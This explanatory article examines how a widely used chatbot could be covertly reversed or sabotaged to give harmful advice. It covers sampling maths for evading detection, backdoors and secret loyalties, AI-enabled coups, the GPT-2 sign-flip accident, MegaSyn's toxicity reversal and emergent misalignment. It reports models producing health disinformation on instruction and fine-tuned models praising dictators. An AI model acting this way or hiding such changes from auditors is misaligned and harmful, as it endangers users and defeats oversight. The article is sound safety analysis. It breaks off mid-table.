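# Could reversing the outputs of a widely used AI system cause mass harm?

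## The scenario and the parts of an AI service that could be changed

Reversing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means deliberately changing it so that it produces the opposite of what its developers built it to produce, such as harmful advice in place of good advice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the weekly users of the leading systems at 700 million or more. A single company, the provider, runs each system, so one change can reach all of its users. Nobody has yet caused mass harm this way, but in May 2025 someone made what xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, called an unauthorised modification to its chatbot Grok, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

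Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The British NHS guidance page *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements* advises against it unless a doctor has agreed, because ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely. Paracetamol is safe at the lowest dose that controls the pain. A reversed answer would recommend ibuprofen and warn him against paracetamol. It could have the same length and considerate tone as the correct answer, with the two drug names swapped, and a reader without medical training would notice nothing odd.

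### What "reverse" could mean

That example is a bad guide to most of what a chatbot does, because the question has a clear opposite answer. If reversal means literal negation, the system states the contrary of whatever it would otherwise have stated, and most of the results would be useless. The negation of "the capital of France is Paris" is false but names no other city, and a cover letter or a page of computer code has no negation. *Reversed stupidity is not intelligence*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can reach the truth by reversing a bad argument, because being right takes precision and there are "a million ways to get it wrong". Likewise, a good answer can be made bad in countless ways, and the word "opposite" does not specify which one.

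Yes-or-no questions about safety are an important exception. But a system that negated everything would also get millions of plain facts wrong at the same time, and once people noticed, they could read each "no" as a "yes".

Reversal could instead mean that the system pursues the opposite goal. What that would involve depends on where a chatbot's behaviour comes from. At the centre of the service is a model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, a vast set of numbers that nobody writes by hand. First, in pre-training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights as the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. Bengio and colleagues report that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet much of an assistant, so developers adjust its behaviour through fine-tuning, a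 much smaller round of further training.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The score, called the reward, combines several signals, and how much each one counts shapes the trained model's behaviour.

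The reward used in training is the closest thing a chatbot has to a written goal, and it combines several measures. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like the answer. Reversing the whole reward would make training favour wrong and unsafe answers, but also answers that people dislike, which would drive users away. This would therefore partly defeat the purpose of anyone who wants the public to keep following the advice.

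The serious case is disguised harm, which is advice meant to hurt that still sounds helpful. It reverses correctness and safety but keeps the fluency, politeness and expert tone. Models can produce such advice when instructed to. *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025) tested five models through their application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other companies' software uses a model. Each model was given standing instructions to answer health questions incorrectly in a formal, authoritative and scientific tone, and was then asked ten questions twice. Of the 100 answers, 88 were health disinformation, including claims that HIV is airborne and that garlic can replace antibiotics. Four of the models complied every time, and the fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied in 8 of its 20 answers.

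Providers have since replaced those models, and Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* that the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude refused or corrected every request for health disinformation, while four other chatbots produced some. This is reassuring about requests from members of the public, but it is weaker evidence about how models respond to instructions from whoever controls the service. The 2025 experiment is closer to that situation, but it measured only whether models would comply. Many of the false claims were familiar myths, which a reader is more likely to recognise than a swapped drug name.

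### The path of a message

The weights are only one part of the service that could be changed. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from the system around it, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Answering the question about ibuprofen involves most of these parts.

In the provider's own app, software adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the prompt for Claude, the company's chatbot, supplies current information and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic updates the prompt from time to time, and the updates do not apply to the API. A hostile edit to the prompt could affect answers on any subject, but only in products that use that prompt. It would not affect an assistant that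 a hospital or bank had built on the same model.

Prompt changes are fast. On a Sunday in April 2025, OpenAI concluded that a new version of GPT-4o was behaving badly, and it changed the system prompt late that night to correct it. Prompt changes can also have effects well outside their apparent subject. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line added to the prompt of its programming tool in April 2026 to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, but the tool got worse at programming, by 3 per cent on one of the company's tests, and the line stayed in place for four days.

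A change to the weights can affect more products, because it takes effect wherever the provider installs the new version, which can include the API and every outside product that depends on it. It also takes longer to prepare, since someone has to train the altered model or obtain one. Installing it is quick by comparison. OpenAI began installing the new GPT-4o on a Thursday and finished on the Friday, and restoring the old version took around 24 hours. Replacing the weights of a running service is also routine. OpenAI had released five major updates to that model's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

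A change to the weights might also last longer than a change to the prompt, because it is harder to spot. A prompt is ordinary text, so a colleague who opens it can see a bad instruction, but nobody can find the advice about warfarin by looking through billions of numbers. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a study of secret and unauthorised changes to AI systems, argue that corrupted training data is potentially harder to deal with than altered conventional software because its effect becomes part of what the model has learned.

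Many services also run filters, which check the question or the answer for harmful content and block it. Removing a filter would let through harmful material that the model could already produce, either for users who ask for it or in combination with some other change, but it would not make good advice bad. A filter that blocks too much could instead do harm by withholding useful warnings. Changes to filters can reach users as soon as the provider updates them, without any new training.

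The tools a chatbot uses could also be changed. A chatbot may search the web or consult a database before it answers, and false material in those sources can lead a sound model to give a false answer. This affects only questions for which the chatbot uses that tool. Some systems are agents, meaning that they take actions such as running code or sending messages. Through these tools, an agent's error can have effects outside the system without anyone having to read and believe it first.

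Finally, servers determine which copy of the model handles the question and with what settings. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing fault in August 2025 that sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. It affected 0.8 per cent of that model's requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. The share stayed at or below 0.18 per cent on Amazon's cloud service, which also sells access to the model, and below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. A separate error inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A deliberate change of settings can also lower quality. In March 2026 Anthropic reduced its programming tool's default amount of reasoning to shorten long waits, then reversed the decision about five weeks later after users complained.

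Problems like these make answers worse but don't reverse them, and changing a server setting would be a poor way to produce plausible bad advice about painkillers. The servers matter more because whoever controls them also controls which weights produce the answers. Banerjee and Aarne regard the replacement of the legitimate model with an altered one as a real concern.

### How much to change, and how visibly

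Someone with access to one of these parts would have to choose between a total reversal, which changes nearly all outputs, and a selective one, which changes outputs only for some topics, users or occasions. A selective reversal might affect only answers about combining medicines, for example. A change can also be open, meaning that users notice it at once, or covert, meaning that its maker designed it to look like normal behaviour.

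These choices constrain each other. Banerjee and Aarne consider a consistent political slant relatively easy to find, because testers need only keep asking about politics. They are more worried about a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger and so can go unnoticed throughout testing. A total reversal would affect every answer, so almost any test question would expose it. A change meant to stay hidden will therefore usually have to leave most answers alone. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous the scenario is concerns how many answers a change could affect without being detected.

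There is some evidence that this constraint is looser than it sounds. In both episodes that Anthropic describes, users reported poorer answers for weeks while the company struggled to distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The routing fault began on 5 August 2025, and Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September. But these problems were mild and unintended, and most answers remained usable. They show that a broad decline in quality can go unexplained for a month, but not that systematically dangerous advice could.

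### Who might do it

An outside attacker would have to break into the provider's systems or corrupt something the provider takes in, such as public training data. Insiders have an advantage because they already have legitimate access, and Banerjee and Aarne worry about both junior staff and executives. Junior engineers and researchers handle the training data and the weights directly, and their work attracts less attention than an executive's. Executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal review that is supposed to check them. An owner may have the same powers and might not need to break any company rule. A government could act as an outside attacker with far greater resources, recruit an employee, or put legal or political pressure on a company in its own territory.

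Banerjee and Aarne judge states the most likely to attempt an attack on a model's integrity, insiders moderately likely, and terrorist organisations moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed. These ratings are the two researchers' judgements rather than a count of cases. The researchers also include AI systems that tamper with the training of their successors, which fall outside a scenario about human actors.

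Motive probably rules out more potential attackers than access does. An intelligence service usually wants something particular, such as weaknesses in a rival's software. Criminals want money, and Banerjee and Aarne leave them off the main list because ransomware and theft pay better. The owner of a chatbot company would destroy the trust the business depends on. Few of these people would benefit from indiscriminate harm to the public, and the groups most likely to want it tend to have the least money and skill. A selective reversal, aimed at one country or profession, fits more of the plausible motives. An aggrieved insider is harder to rule out by motive, because that person may have good access and no coherent aim.

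### What would count as mass harm

In this reference, mass harm means hundreds of deaths that would not otherwise have happened, or a comparable loss, such as thousands of serious injuries or the prolonged failure of services that a large population depends on. This threshold is a working figure, not an established standard. One fatal bleed after a bad answer about ibuprofen falls below it, but a very low death rate could meet it, because one death per million among 700 million users would be 700 deaths. A low rate is also hard to detect. Some people on warfarin have serious bleeds anyway, and a few hundred more across many countries might not stand out in any one hospital.

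Whether a reversal could reach that level depends on whether anyone with a reason to make the change could do so, how long it would last before the provider or the public noticed and someone undid it, and how much harm it would cause in that time. Many users would ignore the advice, check it with a pharmacist, or be asking about something that cannot hurt them.

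## Theoretical arguments about opposite goals, concealment and reliance on one system

Writers on AI safety were discussing reversed systems years before chatbots became popular. They had in mind an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can do, with its goal written into it as a utility function. This function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the system takes whatever action leads to the highest number. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a function V that captures human values exactly, and argues that a system built to maximise V is close in design to one that maximises −V.

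### A goal and its negative

Suppose there are only three possible outcomes, and a function V gives a flourishing world a score of 100, an empty world 0 and a world of endless torture −1,000. A system that maximises V picks the flourishing world. Putting a minus sign in front of V changes the scores to −100, 0 and 1,000, so the same system, with the same skill, picks the world of endless torture.

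Most wrong goals would not have this result. A system told only to make paperclips, the standard example in this literature, might kill everyone for raw material, but it would have no reason to keep anyone alive to suffer. To aim at a fate worse than death, a system needs some description of what people would find worse than death, and V contains one. Yudkowsky calls such outcomes hyperexistential risks. He suggests they might come about through a hardware fault that flips the sign, or through an extortionist who threatens to bring about whatever V ranks lowest. He does not discuss sabotage, but a saboteur would also benefit from having V to reverse, because the developers would already have done the hard work of describing what hurts people.

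One apparent remedy is to add a decoy to the system's goal, giving it the function U = V + W. V is the intended goal, and W sets an enormous penalty on something meaningless that would never happen by itself. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. While the sign of U is correct, W makes almost no difference because nobody is producing these papers. If the sign flips, the penalty becomes an enormous reward, and the system fills the universe with the papers, killing everyone but torturing nobody. The decoy works only if the fault reverses all of U. If only V is reversed, the penalty remains, and the system would pursue the worst outcomes while still avoiding the paper.

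Yudkowsky thinks the decoy would fail anyway, because a capable system would have a reason to remove it. The papers are unlikely to exist unless the system is averse to them, so its best way to avoid them is to leave W out of its successor. He calls such a function not reflectively consistent, meaning that a system with it would not choose to keep it. He suggests a repair in which W penalises a harmless event that would sometimes happen anyway, with a weight low enough that the system puts only a little effort into preventing it.

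In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann doubts that the inconsistency is insurmountable. He suggests that the system could also value keeping its function unchanged, but admits that it is unclear how to build in such a commitment. He also likes a proposal by the researcher Stuart Armstrong that needs no decoy. Under this proposal, one excellent outcome scores 1, another scores −1, and everything else scores 0. Maximising this function produces the first outcome and minimising it produces the second, so a flipped sign does no harm. That holds only under certain assumptions about which mixtures of outcomes the system can bring about, and someone would still have to specify the two excellent outcomes.

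Yudkowsky would prefer that an AI never represent the worst outcomes. An early AGI would carry out limited tasks and avoid every side effect that its operators had not approved, so it would need no description of horrors. If it learned from labelled examples, death and anything worse would share the single label "bad". Reversing this system could still kill everyone. Yudkowsky regards that danger as unavoidable in any machine powerful enough to be very useful. He compares it to a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 but would give −34 if one sign were flipped, a risk that people manage by preventing errors.

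Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model offers little protection against harm on the scale of hundreds of deaths. Developers can try to exclude some of it, such as how to make weapons, but a system cannot give safety advice without ordinary facts about what injures people. For example, a chatbot can warn a man on warfarin about ibuprofen only if its training has covered the danger of combining them, and a saboteur could use the same information to make it recommend the combination.

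### Would anyone fail to notice?

Online discussion of Yudkowsky's argument has mostly concerned whether developers would catch the error. One such error occurred at OpenAI in 2019, when a flipped sign trained a text model overnight to produce the worst output it could. Sceptics argued that such a serious mistake would show up long before release. In their view, a system trained from the start on the reverse of its objective usually learns nothing, and one that did learn would behave badly while still too weak to hide it, so its developers would turn it off. One participant estimated the chance of such a system killing everyone before anyone noticed at less than one in a million. Others answered that disasters in complex systems often happen because several safeguards fail together, and that a sign could flip after release, when the system had already passed its tests.

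The sceptics seem to be right about accidents, but sabotage is harder to rule out with the same argument. An accidental sign error affects everything the system does, whereas a saboteur can limit a change to a few answers. Tests before release also can't detect a change made afterwards.

The argument about signs also fits language models poorly. A chatbot in use does not contain V or anything like it. The reward exists only during training, and its effects are scattered across the model's weights, so there is no single sign to flip. Crude damage to the weights is also easy to see. Banerjee and Aarne point out that adding random noise to them causes a sharp drop in performance, which developers can spot by comparing the model with the earlier versions they routinely save.

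Corrupting a model that gives good advice should take far less effort than building a harmful model from nothing, because the model already has most of the knowledge that bad advice requires. Researchers can study how much less by counting the training examples or instructions that a given change needs. Work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it give hostile answers in unrelated conversations, suggests that the effort can be small. It also suggests that a change may affect more of the model's behavior than its maker intended, which would make the change easier to find.

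### How much checking it takes to find a change

Suppose someone alters a share p of a system's outputs, and a reviewer who would recognise an altered output checks n outputs at random. Each check has a 1 − p chance of landing on a normal output, so the chance that the reviewer misses the change is (1 − p)^n.

| Share of outputs altered | Chance that 500 checks miss the change | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
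|---|---|---|
| 10% | effectively zero | 29 |
| 1% | about 0.7% | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 61% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 95% | 29,956 |

The first check would expose a total reversal. A change to 0.01 per cent of outputs would very probably go undetected in a test of 500 questions, yet it would corrupt 100 answers in every million. As a rule of thumb, if a fraction p of outputs is changed, a 95 per cent chance of detection takes about 3/p checks.

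The formula assumes that the reviewer always recognises an altered answer. If the reviewer recognises one only with probability r, the chance of missing the change becomes (1 − pr)^n. With 1 per cent of outputs altered and a reviewer who spots one altered answer in ten, the chance of missing the change in 500 checks rises from 0.7 per cent to 61 per cent. Most reviewers without medical training would miss swapped drug names, so the choice of reviewer can matter as much as the number of checks.

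It also assumes that one bad answer proves tampering. Ordinary models make mistakes, so a reviewer who finds a dangerous answer may reasonably treat it as one more error. Suppose an untouched model gives dangerous answers to 1 per cent of a set of questions, and tampering raises this to 1.01 per cent. Even if the developers knew the original rate exactly, they would need to check about four million answers before the difference reached two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. To detect a change this small, they would therefore need evidence beyond the error count, such as a pattern in the errors or a record of who had edited what.

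The third assumption is random sampling, and without it a change can be easier or harder to detect. A change that affects 0.01 per cent of all outputs might affect half of the answers about taking painkillers with warfarin. A tester who asked ten such questions would miss it about one time in a thousand. The formula also supports Banerjee and Aarne's view that a political slant is easier to find than a backdoor. With a backdoor, the share of altered answers in the test can be zero, however high it is among real users. The chance of missing the change, (1 − p)^n, is then 1 for every n, so more tests of the same kind do not help.

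The calculation changes if the provider keeps checking live answers after release. If it checks a random fraction c of them, each altered answer has a probability cr of being detected. On average, 1/(cr) altered answers will go out before the first detection, regardless of p. For example, a provider that checked one answer in 100,000, with reviewers who recognised half of the bad ones, would find the change after about 200,000 altered answers. That would take 20 million answers in all if p were 1 per cent, and two billion if p were 0.01 per cent. Altering a smaller share of answers therefore delays discovery without increasing the number of people who receive a bad one. It also makes it more likely that the provider will replace the model before many altered answers have gone out.

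That result is less reassuring if the few altered answers are the ones that matter most. For example, 200,000 wrong answers about blood thinners might do a great deal of harm, unlike the same number of wrong dates in history essays. The result also depends on providers sampling live conversations at random and having experts read them, which would have to be checked for each company.

### Changes that serve someone

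So far the altered answers have been fixed in advance, but a more capable model could be given a goal and left to choose the means. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without operators, auditors or users knowing. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at the company.

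*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by the same group, sorts these models along two dimensions. Activation breadth describes when the loyalty takes effect. At the narrow end, a single password triggers it, and at the broad end, the model continuously searches for opportunities to act on it. Action breadth describes what the model does once the loyalty is active, from one pre-set action to any action the model judges suitable. The warfarin example is narrow on both dimensions because it involves a fixed swap on one subject. A model that looked for ways to help a particular government in any conversation would be broad on both.

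In terms of the formula, activation breadth largely determines p. Action breadth affects r, because a reviewer who has learned to recognise one planted falsehood will recognise copies of it, but may see nothing in common between a slanted summary and weak code. Joe Kwon explains in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that such breadth undermines some existing tools for finding backdoors. These tools look for the shortcut that training creates between a trigger and a fixed response, which may not exist if the model decides case by case whether to act.

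Kwon also suggests that defenders could look for signs of a loyalty inside the model, since it has to represent its principal somehow and weigh up whether a situation is worth the risk. These signs may be visible even when the model does nothing. He expects a general loyalty to need more training data than a simple backdoor, which would give data checks more to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who could only question a model did better once they knew the principal, but still seldom found the loyalty, while checks on the training data reliably identified the planted examples. Kwon is more cautious about data checks, because other experiments have given models a favourable attitude to a country by training them on text that never mentioned it. A strategy is very different from a favourable attitude, however, and nobody knows whether it could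 be passed on in the same way.

A secret loyalty also differs from a reversal in that its purpose is to benefit somebody, and harm to users would be a means or a side effect. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that this limits how destructive such a model could be, because the principal has to stay alive, has a family and associates, and would probably rule some things out. It also argues that someone is unlikely to train an extremist worldview into a model, since few people both hold such views and have the necessary access. These are arguments against extinction and indiscriminate harm, but they do not exclude a few hundred deaths in a country that the principal regards as an enemy.

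### The argument for catastrophe

The most alarming theory, which has little to do with advice, comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It argues that very advanced AI could let a small group or even one person seize control of a state, including an established democracy. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many of them will refuse. If AI systems did those jobs, whoever controlled the systems would no longer need that cooperation.

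The report describes three routes. Institutions might openly adopt AI systems that obey one leader, AI systems might have secret loyalties, or a few people might have sole access to the best systems for designing weapons, planning and hacking. Secret loyalties are the closest to a covert reversal. A chief executive could order the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models loyal to him. Those models would help build their successors and could pass the loyalty on, eventually to systems bought by an army. The plotters might not need the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

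Many things would have to go wrong in sequence for this to happen. Forethought states that all three routes depend on AI far more advanced than existed in April 2025, and that the first two also depend on governments and armies using it. It thought then that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent system undetected would be very difficult because it would take so much technical work. It expected this obstacle to shrink as AI took over the work and fewer employees were in a position to object. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2025 judgement is a poor guide to the present. Outsiders could in principle measure how much AI research goes ahead without close human scrutiny and how much authority armies have given to AI systems.

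A secret loyalty can cause a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once. First, training has to produce the intended loyalty, but it might instead produce a general hostility that developers would notice. Second, the model has to hide the loyalty from developers who can read its written reasoning, monitor its communications and examine its weights. Investigators have no comparable access to a human suspected of spying. Third, the model has to be capable enough, and placed well enough, to act. For a catastrophe on the scale of a coup, it might need to automate AI research, persuade people with superhuman skill, or control large numbers of robots.

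Mass harm through bad advice requires much less. The false answers can be fixed in advance, so the model does not have to plan or understand anyone's interests, and millions of people already ask chatbots about their health. The reversal would still have to stay hidden and persist. Providers often train their models further, which may cause a loyalty or a backdoor to fade. How long a reversal could last depends on how much hidden behaviour survives later training, which is also a question for experiments.

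### Many people, one system

A single disease can destroy a field planted with one variety of wheat. Computer security specialists have long compared such fields to networks in which every machine runs the same software. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) extend the comparison to decisions, where the worry is that people who rely on one algorithm will all go wrong together when it fails. They also show that a shared algorithm can do damage even when it doesn't fail.

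Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, with some error, or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor that sells the same list to everyone. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. If both buy the list, the second firm gets the vendor's second choice, with whatever mistakes the list contains. If the second firm had made its own ranking, it would have judged the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by buying the list whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither bought it.

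The theorem shows that individually sensible choices can leave everyone worse off. It should not be applied to chatbots in general, because the loss comes from two firms competing for the same candidates, and two patients who ask about warfarin are not competing. Even in hiring, the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare, though it leaves open whether the same is true in other models.

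The agricultural analogy is more relevant to sabotage. Suppose that each AI system has a 1 per cent chance of being sabotaged in a given year. If everyone uses the same system, there is a 1 per cent chance that everyone is affected. If people divide equally among ten systems that fail independently, the average share of people affected is still 1 per cent. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is negligible, but the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10 per cent, and each failure would affect a tenth of people.

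That is plainly an improvement if the disaster in question is a coup or the collapse of a country's services. It may not be for a threshold of several hundred deaths, because a tenth of a very large user base could be enough to reach it. This also assumes that the systems are independent. Many products with different names use the same few models, and those models may share training data, cloud companies and staff who have moved between providers. The market shares of chatbot brands therefore understate how much people rely on a single system.

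### Why the damage might stay limited

Having several providers also lets users compare answers from different models. A person who secretly alters one company's model is unlikely to have altered its rivals' models too, so a hospital or ministry could put the same question to three systems and investigate when one answer differs. Comparison is less useful for finding accidental flaws, because companies that train models in similar ways may end up with similar flaws. It also fails if one actor infiltrates several companies, or if one company gets so far ahead that no other model is good enough to check its answers against. Finally, someone has to make the comparison, and a person asking a chatbot about a sore back may see no reason to ask a second one when the first sounds sure of itself.

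A loyalty planted on purpose is easier to defend against than a harmful goal that arose by accident in four other ways. Defenders can run the attacker's procedure on their own model and study the traces it leaves. They can monitor employees' requests to AI systems, since anyone who wanted an AI system to help with the tampering would have to describe the task. They can test for loyalty to particular people and states, because the list of plausible ones is fairly short. And once they have identified a culprit, they can keep that person away from the next model.

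*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that the threat of prison or a ruined career can deter people but not a training process. But it also notes that an intelligent attacker who knows which tests the auditors use can keep adjusting the model until it passes them. Which point matters more depends on how well the auditors keep their tests secret.

Several of these advantages are weaker against someone who simply wants to hurt people. Auditors would have no principal to test for, so they would have to list possible harms instead, and that list is much longer. An aggrieved employee may not care about being caught. Catching the culprit prevents a second attempt, but the first may already have reached millions of users. Being able to reproduce the attack and monitoring employees remain useful whatever the motive.

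The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument for resilience that extends beyond the AI companies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to resemble earlier technologies and want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risks. In slides based on this work, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold over decades and says society's preparations are on track, though work remains. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology.

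For a reversed chatbot, that dispute about the long run matters less than the protections people have now. Packets of ibuprofen carry warnings, pharmacists ask about other medicines, and doctors monitor patients on warfarin with blood tests. None of these depends on the chatbot being honest. But chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people within a few years, and someone who follows a chatbot's advice using tablets they already have at home may not see a pharmacist at all. How much the rest of society protects people depends on how often they check such advice and how often they follow it when it is wrong, neither of which can be worked out from theory.

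## Laboratory experiments that reversed or corrupted a model's behaviour

OpenAI's 2019 sign flip is a small real example of the reversed system that Yudkowsky imagined. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how it happened. OpenAI's researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model with 774 million weights, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People picked the best of four continuations at a time, and about 5,000 of these choices were enough to train a second model to predict which text people would prefer. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to produce text with a high predicted rating.

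A high rating alone is a poor target. When the researchers trained a model on an automatic sentiment score and nothing else, it continued a passage about a woman in love with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". They therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which gave this objective:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the predicted rating of a continuation, π is the probability that the model in training gives it, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. For example, if training has made a continuation 100 times as likely as it was, the penalty is about 4.6β. The average penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

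Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug while reorganising their code. They write that it flipped the sign of the reward, which alone would usually produce incoherent text, but that it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. As a result, the model wrote fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible.

| Objective | What training favours |
|---|---|
| r − β log(π/ρ), as intended | Natural text that people rate highly |
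| −r − β log(π/ρ) | Natural text that people rate badly |
| −r + β log(π/ρ) | Badly rated text that the original model would almost never write |

Taken literally, the explanation describes the last row, which should produce gibberish, because the optimal model under that objective always produces a single continuation that has a low rating and was extremely unlikely to begin with. GPT-2's actual output fits the middle row. Under that row's objective, the optimal model multiplies the original probability of each continuation by e^(−r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one, so badly rated text becomes more common while nonsense stays rare.

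Perhaps "the reward" in this explanation means the whole of R. Flipping R would turn the penalty into a bonus, and also flipping the penalty's sign would turn it back into a penalty. That would give the middle row, but this is an inference, because Ziegler and colleagues do not show the faulty code or write out the objective it produced. OpenAI's shorter account, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), repeats the explanation without adding detail.

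The reversed model produced sexually explicit text because the researchers had asked raters to treat such text as strongly negative, even when it was cheerful. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. As with Yudkowsky's V, the ratings already contained a description of what people dislike.

This was a total reversal, and it was obvious. Training a model towards the lowest rating produces the output people dislike most, which is also the easiest to recognise. The text stayed fluent, but the model was useless for its task. Causing the fault required access to the training code, and it affected a research model, not a public service. It lasted until the end of the run because the researchers were asleep. They suggest letting anyone who rates the text halt the training, just as Toyota workers can pull an Andon cord to stop a production line. That should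 work for output this glaring, but few raters would halt the training over a subtle error such as two swapped drug names.

### Reversing part of an objective

A system can stay useful if only part of its objective changes. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, tried this on purpose while preparing a talk for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons. Its software, MegaSyn, designs new molecules, guided by models that predict their effects. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues published an account of the experiment in 2022, and Ekins reproduces it in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

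MegaSyn, a program that generates molecules, normally rewards predicted activity against a disease target and penalises predicted toxicity. Researchers changed it to reward both. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than those agents.

These results were predictions, and nobody made or tested any of the substances. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Urbina and Ekins were uneasy about having run the program at all and decided to go no further. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told the magazine that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review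 of computational drug design, similarly says that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but not that the molecules were toxic.

The change affected every molecule but reversed only one of the two qualities in the score. The system stayed capable because everything that made its molecules resemble plausible drugs was still in place. The team had the easiest possible access, since it owned the software and could edit the score directly. A comparable change to a chatbot would usually require retraining it. MegaSyn was a commercial tool, which makes this experiment more realistic than the GPT-2 accident, but the company ran the altered version privately and no customer depended on it.

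Further training can target a single subject. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) considers a developer who uses somebody else's training software to make a model less hateful. In the experiment, the software reversed people's recorded preferences about hate speech and left their other preferences alone. A reward model trained on this data would learn to favour hateful responses that people had rejected.

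Overall accuracy fell surprisingly little when the software reversed all the relevant preferences, from 65.7 to 59.1 per cent for one reward model and from 66.7 to 63.4 per cent for the other. A developer would be more likely to notice the problem by measuring accuracy separately for each subject. Entezami and Naseh report that language models trained with the corrupted rewards moved towards undesirable behaviour on the targeted subject. This was a true selective reversal, but it required control of the training software, used reward models that were tiny by current standards, and was not tested on a provider's production system.

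### A narrow change that spreads

A change meant to affect only one of a model's behaviours may also affect others, as in emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which OpenAI was then using in ChatGPT, and several other models on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer whose code contained an undisclosed security flaw. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that the fine-tuned models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code.

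To measure the effect, Betley and colleagues had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well it fitted human interests) and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, to exclude nonsense. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected for their interesting results, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

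Control models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. In a second control, the researchers kept the insecure code but presented it as material for a security course, and the misalignment largely disappeared. The flawed code alone therefore could not explain the misalignment in these models. The misalignment seemed to depend on whether the training examples implied that the assistant was harming the person who had asked for help.

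In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the comparison on newer models. They sampled 30 answers to each of the eight selected questions and reported the average alignment score, not the share of bad answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
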